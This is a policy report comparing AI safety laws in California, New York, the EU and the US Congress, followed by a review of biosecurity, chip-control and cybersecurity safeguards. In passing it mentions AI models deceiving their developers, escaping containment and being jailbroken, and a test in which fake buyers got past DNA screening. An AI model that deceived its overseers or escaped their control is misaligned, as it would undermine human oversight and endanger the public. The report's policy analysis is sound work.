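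New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that can make further rules, so New York may be able to respond to a new danger faster than California, where changes to the main duties need a new law.

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties only in August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined any developer yet.

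| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same | 10²⁵ training operations, with any revenue |
| Outside verification | Not required | Not required | The Commission can test models itself |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
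| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU has also written a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The clearest advantage of a law over a voluntary commitment is that both companies must still obey the Act.

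### What the incident rules leave out

All of these reporting deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic failed to notice the January break-in for about seven months, so the deadlines would not have led to an earlier report, which only better monitoring could have done.

The definitions of what must be reported are a bigger problem. SB 53 requires a report for theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025 would probably not have qualified, nor would the break-in at Hugging Face unless investigators had found the kind of deception the law covers.

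Requiring incident reports is California's most useful power against new kinds of misuse, but it covers very little of that misuse. An early warning is most valuable while the harm is still small, yet SB 53 mostly requires reports after people have been killed or injured. Europe's code of practice is better in this respect because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories should report within five days. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

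Disclosure about internal use is another gap. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, normally every three months, and Europe's code calls for information on how developers use their models to build and test others. But Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what companies should disclose. They suggest reporting, for example, how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only regulators or trusted evaluators would receive the most sensitive information.

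SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. It does not clearly protect someone who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR, which Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him for doing.

### Fines and thresholds

The American fines are small. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in California's maximum for one violation, $1 million, about every ten minutes, and could easily treat it as a cost of business. Europe's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion for the same company. Bad publicity and the cost of a court case may well deter a company more than California's fine.

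The thresholds mostly resolve a common objection to AI laws, that they burden small developers who cannot afford a legal department. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties in California and New York, and very few universities could pay for 10²⁵ operations.

But a threshold based on computing power can also let a dangerous model through. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from, then multiplying by six. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters at each step and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

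6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, although V3 was among the best open-weight models when it came out. Distillation makes compute thresholds even less reliable, because it gives a small model some of the abilities of a large one. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it, which is sensible but requires someone to notice the model first.

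Open-weight developers object more specifically that they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A rule that required every developer to be able to recall its models would in effect ban open weights. That might be justified for a model with dangerous biological abilities, but banning other open models would be a serious loss to the researchers and small companies that rely on them. The AI Act exempts free and open models from some of its paperwork, unless they pose a systemic risk.

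None of these laws applies to state programmes. The AI Act excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and no Californian or EU regulator can inspect a foreign intelligence agency. Laws can still make it harder for a government to steal a model. The AI Act requires adequate security, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect their weights. Of the 2023 White House commitments, companies scored worst on protecting weights, so a legal duty can add more there than in most areas.

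### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. This is a recent change, since an earlier version of one bill would probably have displaced the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

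Anthropic had circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) described its terms in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | Who evaluates models | Rules for release | Who can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government | Remain |
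| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | The government | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No government standards | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Mostly overridden |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

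The July bill had a better definition of an incident than SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have had to report loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would very likely have counted. But a customer's misuse would still have counted only if it led to a catastrophe, so the definition would have missed most novel misuse.

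It also scaled its duties to the size of the company. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that any developer above 10²⁶ operations would have had to report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a safety framework and an annual audit. Only the largest, roughly five companies, would have needed a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. This answers the worry about small developers well, because an incident report costs far less than an audit and may be just as useful to other companies.

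Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The act is the only one of the three that would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Licensing gives officials the most control over known dangers, but like any review before launch, it can miss new kinds of misuse, so officials would need to keep checking for them after granting a licence.

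### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is still a discussion draft, and the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the legislation would require incident reports, impose civil penalties and create a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

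The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people. Unlike most penalties, liability can apply to a harm that nobody listed in advance, so a company that may have to pay for any damage its agents cause has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has mentioned. But because the clause covers unintended behaviour, it would help the victims of an escaped agent more than the victims of a customer who deliberately used a model to hurt someone.

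The government's lack of expertise is a serious objection to putting its evaluators in charge. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that the blueprint's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods that did not yet exist. A law that requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well may produce paperwork that reassures people without showing that AI systems are safe.

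Britain's AISI has shown that a government body can build tests as demanding as those of any company. This took money and skilled staff, and a law can provide for both. Regulators can start by requiring what is already feasible, such as incident reports and tests of hacking ability, and leave the harder audits until the methods improve.

The slowness of binding rules is harder to fix. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, most of its duties would not begin until July 2028. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write its main rules. By comparison, OpenAI released two models with a Critical cybersecurity rating within about two months in the autumn of 2026.

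The delay has led the lawmakers who wrote the laws in California, New York and Illinois to ask developers for another voluntary commitment in the meantime. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, they called on developers to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outside verification, and said it should not replace legislation. Such a limit would face the antitrust problem that makes companies nervous about agreeing to slow down together.

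### Would binding rules help China?

The draft SAFE AI Act goes further than the other bills by letting the government limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. It could also require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. Opponents argue that such rules would give China the lead, since Chinese developers would not have to obey them.

How much binding rules would reduce the American lead in AI depends greatly on the kind of rule. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, as Epoch AI estimated. If every release had to wait a month for review, the lead in publicly available models would fall to six months. It would not keep falling, because a company can train its next model while officials review the last one.

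A limit on the pace of development would reduce the American lead more than incident reports or a short review would. If it slowed American companies by a fifth and Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would shrink by 2.4 months a year and disappear in about three years. This probably overstates the loss, since Chinese developers who copy American models would have less to copy. The risk of losing the lead is still a strong reason to reserve such limits for emergencies or for an agreement that includes China, but it does little to justify rejecting incident reports or a short review.

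### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic said its proposal would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Critics focused on the evaluators and the power to block a model.

Evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any government standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He is probably right, because developers choose their own evaluators and a strict one would lose customers. Licensing evaluators would help, and so would letting the regulator assign one to each developer.

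To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

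Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after its treatment in June. A court can make officials explain their decisions, which protects every developer. But a dangerous model can do a lot of damage during a court case. A better arrangement would let officials impose a short emergency stop and require them to justify it in court within days.

The draft's most serious fault in dealing with new kinds of misuse is that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could respond to a new kind of danger. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

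### How the government stopped two models

Amazon's researchers reportedly found the jailbreak behind the June shutdown. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. About a day later, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that led it to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Rasser. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding, or whether Anthropic had a proper chance to respond to it.

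The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. These rules fit cases like an engineer handing over blueprints. An analysis for the Harvard Law Review pointed out that a person who sends questions to Claude gets answers, but the model stays on its server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Public access to Fable 5 returned a week later, and in late July Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled.

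The order was also a poor match for the danger because it restricted users by nationality, while a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. It shut out foreign employees of Anthropic who might have helped to repair the flaw. The Commerce Department used an export control because that was the power it already had.

Rasser concludes that the United States needs a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models. The agency would check claims like Amazon's by a set procedure and apply the same process to every developer. It would also have a range of emergency remedies, so officials would not have to choose between a total ban and doing nothing. Over time, allied countries could accept one another's reviews, which would save companies from repeating them.

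A new agency might come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. Rasser replies that the existing system is already worse, because a private company's unconfirmed claim took a competitor's models off the market. This is a good argument against the status quo, but it does not show that a new agency would resist the same pressure. There are few experts, and they move between AI companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports.

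An agency could reduce the danger of capture by publishing the reasons for its decisions, limiting how soon its officials can join a developer, and paying them enough to stay. Capture is also easier to detect in an agency that publishes its decisions than in private phone calls.

Without such a procedure, companies may also find it hard to refuse a supposedly voluntary one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, called the White House's unpublished framework for testing models "voluntary" in name only. After the events of June, a developer may well submit its model for the 30-day access period even though no law requires it. The government then gets much of the power of a licensing system without the published criteria or rights of appeal that a law would normally include.

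A similar pressure is developing around the September accord. Hashim and colleagues reported that by 4 December the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the promise easier to check, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed it.

### Evidence that law changes what companies do

An emergency order can change a company's behaviour overnight. It is harder to show that ordinary regulation changes routine safety work, but coordinated disclosure provides some evidence. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) examines whether outsiders could find a public way to report a security flaw to the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main stock index. The companies were checked in spring 2023 and again in January 2025, while the EU was introducing new cybersecurity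 laws.

The number of companies with such a channel rose from 20 to 37. Much of the increase came from an easy step, adding a small file called security.txt to a website to tell researchers whom to contact. Twenty-five companies added the file, but only ten set up new disclosure programmes with rules for reporting and handling flaws. Seven of the 17 companies that gained a channel had only the file.

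Two of the eight companies that answered the researchers' questions mentioned legal compliance as a benefit, and for one of them it was the main goal. That company had put up the file quickly while it was still building a full programme. Germany had not yet written the EU's NIS2 directive on network security into national law, and the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act were still 20 months away. This suggests that even a law not yet in force can get a slow organisation to take a first step.

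Neef and colleagues could not establish that the laws caused the increase, and acknowledged that their questionnaires might have raised awareness. They had no comparison group of similar companies outside the EU, where disclosure programmes may also have been spreading. The study is therefore modest evidence that regulation gets large companies to open a disclosure channel. It provides less evidence on whether they repair flaws faster, although repair was the step at which Project Glasswing stalled. Several companies said they lacked staff or money for the work.

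### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act now imposes firmer duties on companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to report it in three stages:

1. An early warning within 24 hours.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

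The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, with a final report due a month after the notification. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and fix flaws without delay for as long as they support the product. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

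Giving governments early news of flaws is risky, as China's 48-hour rule shows. The narrower European duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so a spy agency would gain less from a leaked report and victims would gain more from a prompt warning. National teams can also delay passing on the details if wider circulation would be dangerous. The Act has lighter rules for the non-profit organisations that support open-source software and exempts them from fines, which matters because so many essential programs depend on volunteers.

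The narrow trigger also limits the law's effect on the flaws that AI is finding. A manufacturer does not have to tell the authorities about a flaw that only a friendly researcher has found, so most of the unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's queue will stay outside the reporting duty unless attackers find them too.

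## Which safeguards still work when a developer's own checks have failed?

Someone who gets dangerous help from an AI model still needs things the model can't supply, such as DNA, laboratory equipment or a target with an unrepaired flaw. People outside the AI company control most of these, and they can refuse a sale or repair a flaw without knowing that AI was involved. These safeguards can stop misuse that no reviewer foresaw, but they are much weaker against a state that can supply itself.

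### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from specialist manufacturers. A careful manufacturer screens each sequence, using tools like those that Wittmann and colleagues helped repair in 2025, and checks that the customer is real and has a good reason for the order. If something looks wrong, staff ask questions and may refuse or report the order.

Few countries require manufacturers to run either check. The table gives the rules as of early December 2026. Its sources are *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) and, for the new American policy, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

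| | Rule | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want their business | Five years without federal funding, plus penalties for fraud |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | None |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if the act passes | 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
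| China | No national rule | Nobody, though large manufacturers such as BGI have joined an industry screening agreement | None |

Under the American policy, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (DNA's chemical letters) to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who the customer is and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised.

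The biggest improvement is that NIST will now test suppliers' screening by trying to get dangerous orders past it. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An experiment cited in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many suppliers would fail such a test. A fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 manufacturers shipped them. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the industry's screening consortium, who had already promised to check both sequences and customers.

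Privately funded buyers are the largest gap in the policy. A supplier that serves only private customers has no obligation to screen and saves money by not doing so. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would direct the Commerce Secretary to write screening regulations, and NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill so that the rules cover every supplier. Major American manufacturers have endorsed such legislation, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the checks.

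The policy has other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only to newly sold benchtop machines, and that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NIST also has to do a great deal of work quickly without guaranteed funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that someone could still split a purchase among suppliers so that none of them saw the whole order. Verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, who may be able to connect them, but an order that looks harmless by itself will not be reported.

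Officials will also publish the list of approved suppliers. Buyers need this list, but it may also help malicious buyers avoid screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that include making it hard to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. It also aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those did it well, a malicious buyer who chose a supplier at random would face an effective check 72% of the time. A buyer who could identify the suppliers that don't screen could avoid the checks entirely.

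The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* asks suppliers to verify every customer and to have customers update their details every 18 months, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 ministers were considering legislation to make screening compulsory. The EU's proposal is further along but moving slowly. Health ministers first debated it on 16 June, six months after the Commission published it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

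These national rules matter beyond their borders because the market is international. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. This somewhat overstates the problem, since it counts small and large firms equally and some firms may screen without advertising it. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40% of purchases, and that a rule covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would follow it to keep their American customers. A rule that covers only federally funded buyers will affect fewer orders.

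*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that put the security benefit of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how often somebody would attempt an attack, so the finding that benefits exceed costs is more reliable than the exact ratio.

Checks on DNA orders are most likely to stop lone users and small groups, who have to buy from suppliers that don't know them. A state can make its own DNA or order it through a respectable university. It may not even need synthetic DNA because, as Gronvall pointed out, there are many other ways to alter a pathogen's genes. The Soviet Union built its huge biological weapons programme before anyone could order synthetic genes.

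### Checking scientists as well as sequences

Companies that host biological design tools could also check who is using them. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, propose a system modelled on the rules that make banks verify their customers and watch for money laundering. It has three tiers:

1. **Institutions vouch for users.** A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and the purpose of the work. The host decides which institutions to trust and sets a higher bar for more dangerous tools.
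2. **The host screens what the tool produces.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and harmful functions. If a design looks worrying and doesn't fit the user's stated purpose, the host can freeze it until a person has reviewed it.
3. **The host watches for patterns.** Several small warnings over weeks or months can trigger a review, but only a person can suspend an account.

For example, software would flag a virus-like protein no matter who designed it. A reviewer would then let a flu vaccine researcher continue, but investigate someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

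The scheme relies less on recognising danger in a sequence, which Feldman and colleagues say current methods cannot do reliably. A host that doesn't know what a new protein would do can still notice that the person designing it has lied about the project. That makes the scheme better suited to new kinds of misuse than a list of forbidden sequences, although its second tier still works largely by comparison with known threats.

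No law in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to require this system, and Feldman and colleagues say that hosts could adopt it at once without legislation. It is therefore another form of self-governance, and a strict host could lose customers to a lenient one, as happens with DNA suppliers. Small firms and independent researchers would need an established institution to sponsor them. Scientists in countries whose universities are unfamiliar to an American host might need a sponsor too.

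Banking's record is also a reason for caution. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. The checks may have deterred crimes that such figures don't count, but banks have had decades of practice, strict laws and large fines, and the biological version would have none of these.

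Vetting would stop impostors and people with no scientific affiliation. It would be less effective against a state that gives its weapons scientists real credentials, because fear for its reputation would do little to stop an institute from following its government's orders. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs an open-weight tool locally avoids all three tiers.

### Restricting the supply of chips

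Governments designed export controls on AI chips with states in mind. Since October 2022 American law has required a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, and people who evade the rule risk prison. Just Security called the chip supply chain the most promising point for governments to control, because a handful of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC make the specialised hardware. The controls do nothing about lone users or criminals, who can rent a model or download a small one.

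Export controls on advanced chips have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had enough money and that its problem was the chip ban. But large numbers of chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

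DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with an earlier version of the controls. Even the think tank's lowest figure would be enough for almost five clusters of that size, and its middle figure would be enough for 68. Controls can therefore block most sales and still leave a government with enough chips for a serious programme. They do more to limit the largest training runs and services with millions of users, which need far more chips in one place.

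A state can also rent computers abroad, make less advanced chips at home, or copy a finished model by distillation. Changes in how companies build AI strengthen chip controls in some ways and weaken them in others. Ansari points out that a model can give better answers if it computes for longer, which makes chips more valuable to a state. But developers can also compress models to run on consumer hardware, which makes controlled chips less necessary.

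Chip controls reduce sales for companies in the country that imposes them and give its rival more reason to build its own chip industry. They also depend on politics. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip that the controls had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Just Security's view that export controls gain time without offering a long-term solution fits the evidence well, so their value depends on how governments use that time.

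### What layers add up to

None of these safeguards is reliable by itself, so biosecurity specialists usually recommend several at once. Zakaria and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The arithmetic is encouraging if an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose an AI company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, DNA screening stops 80% and a check on the scientist stops 70%. If the three work independently, the proportion that gets past them all is

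0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Extra safeguards add the least protection against the most capable attackers, who can avoid them. A state with its own laboratory and staff can avoid the last two of the three safeguards, so 10% of its attempts get through, compared with 0.6% of the lone user's. If it also has its own model, it faces none of the three. A fourth safeguard that stopped half of the remaining attempts would cut the lone user's chance to 0.3%, but it would leave the state's chance unchanged if the state could avoid that one too.

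Repeated attempts widen the gap. Someone with a 0.6% chance of success on each attempt has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. At 10% per attempt, the chance is 65%. The police may stop a lone user before the tenth attempt, whereas a state can keep trying for years.

The 0.6% figure is also optimistic for lone users, because safeguards often share weaknesses. If a convincing false identity fools both the AI company and the DNA manufacturer, the second check adds little to the first. In the worst case, any attempt that gets past the strongest safeguard also gets past the other two, so all three together stop no more than the strongest alone. Independent safeguards need different methods and data, and preferably different people.

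Sabra and colleagues list among existing proposals a "web of prevention", in which local or institutional controls still operate if national oversight fails. This works when a ministry is careless or short of money, but works badly when the government is running the weapons programme, because it can give orders to the local institutions.

### Naming, sanctioning and prosecuting state hackers

Governments that want to punish state hacking usually begin by publicly naming the government they hold responsible. They may then impose sanctions, expel diplomats or bring criminal charges. No international law obliges them to do any of this, so they usually weigh a response against trade and their other interests.

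China provides the best evidence that pressure can work. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and the following year it prepared sanctions. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that breaches by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% in two years.

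But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military had contributed. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding. The improvement did not last. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise, and prosecutors charged two more alleged hackers over a campaign that had continued into that year. At most, the episode suggests that a credible threat of sanctions can reduce one kind of hacking for a few years when the other government also has its own reasons to cut back.

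Russia's response was more discouraging. In April 2021 the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for a large espionage campaign that spread through software from the company SolarWinds. The United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. By the end of 2023, the service's hackers, now usually called Midnight Blizzard, were reading the email of Microsoft's senior executives. Anthropic's 2026 investigation linked the same group to break-ins across Europe.

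North Korea has even less to lose, because it was already under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world when it began large-scale theft. In 2018 American prosecutors charged one of its alleged hackers over the WannaCry attack. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. Sanctions may encourage this kind of hacking, since a country that can't trade normally has more need of stolen money.

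Prosecutors can make foreign travel risky for hackers who are safe from arrest at home. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man at an airport in Milan at the request of American prosecutors, who accused him of stealing Covid-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security. He denied it. The risk of arrest abroad may deter talented graduates with other job offers from hacking for a state, but it is unlikely to change a ministry's plans.

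These cases don't show that deterrence never works, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. States have generally avoided cyberattacks that would kill many people in countries able to retaliate, and fear of the response is one plausible reason. Deterrence seems weakest against spying and theft, which are what state-backed hackers have mostly used commercial AI models to do.

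### Agreements with inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it has no inspectors. By July 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is one of the great successes of disarmament, and promises alone would hardly have convinced rivals that the stockpiles had been destroyed.

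Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave weapons out of their declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its air force used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Members may demand a short-notice inspection of any site they suspect, but no government has done so, partly because an accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing and might face a similar demand in return.

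Inspectors have also uncovered a biological programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq, which denied ever having made biological weapons. They found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme, and the following year inspectors supervised the demolition of its main factory. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had abandoned the programme in the mid-1990s.

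Inspection can therefore work even in biology, where much of the equipment has innocent uses. But Iraq accepted it only after losing a war and while sanctions were crippling its economy. A major power would probably not agree to anything as intrusive.

An AI agreement would need inspectors who could tell what a foreign data centre was doing, and no such agreement exists yet. None of the 20 methods Ansari assessed was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Such a state could tamper with the equipment or misreport which model it was using. An agreement might start with simpler checks, such as counting chips and measuring electricity use. These would reveal a very large undeclared data centre more easily than a small military project inside a declared one.

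### Repairing software before attackers arrive

A defender can repair a weakness without knowing who might attack or why. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that WannaCry would exploit two months later. Hospitals that had installed it were safe from that route of attack, even if they had never considered North Korea a threat.

The law requires prompt repair in only a few places. Since November 2021 a federal directive has required American civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using, normally within a few weeks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on manufacturers, but most private organisations can take as long as they like to install a fix. In 2024 the security ratings firm Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws that the American government lists as already exploited, and 621 days to fix others.

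AI can speed up part of this work. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated systems that find and repair flaws. The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. The planted flaws were probably easier to judge than many real ones, because the organisers knew what they had put there. Someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else, and at a power station they then have to shut down the control system to install it.

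Repairing software flaws faster would help most against criminals and the many state-backed groups that rely on known flaws. A state can instead use a flaw it has kept secret, a stolen password or a bribed employee. Those methods cost more and are harder to use on thousands of targets at once, so faster repair makes a state choose its targets more carefully even when it can't keep the state out.

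### Detecting and treating an outbreak

Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures limit the damage after a pathogen escapes or someone releases it. Surveillance includes hospital reports, laboratory tests and sewage samples. Some laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample, so they can detect the spread of an unfamiliar pathogen that conventional tests, each designed for a particular disease, would miss. Countermeasures include vaccines, drugs and protective equipment.

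Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found three weeks sooner has doubled seven fewer times, so it is 2⁷ = 128 times smaller. An outbreak that would have reached 10,000 infections would be found at about 78.

Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. An international effort called the 100 Days Mission aims to cut that time to about three months for a future disease. Much of the work has to happen in advance, including studying related viruses, preparing factories to switch products and planning clinical trials.

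The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but governments that don't report face no fine. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. No international law requires governments to maintain spare vaccine factories or hospital beds, and their spending on these tends to rise after a disaster and fall when people stop worrying. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that arrived fastest in 2020.

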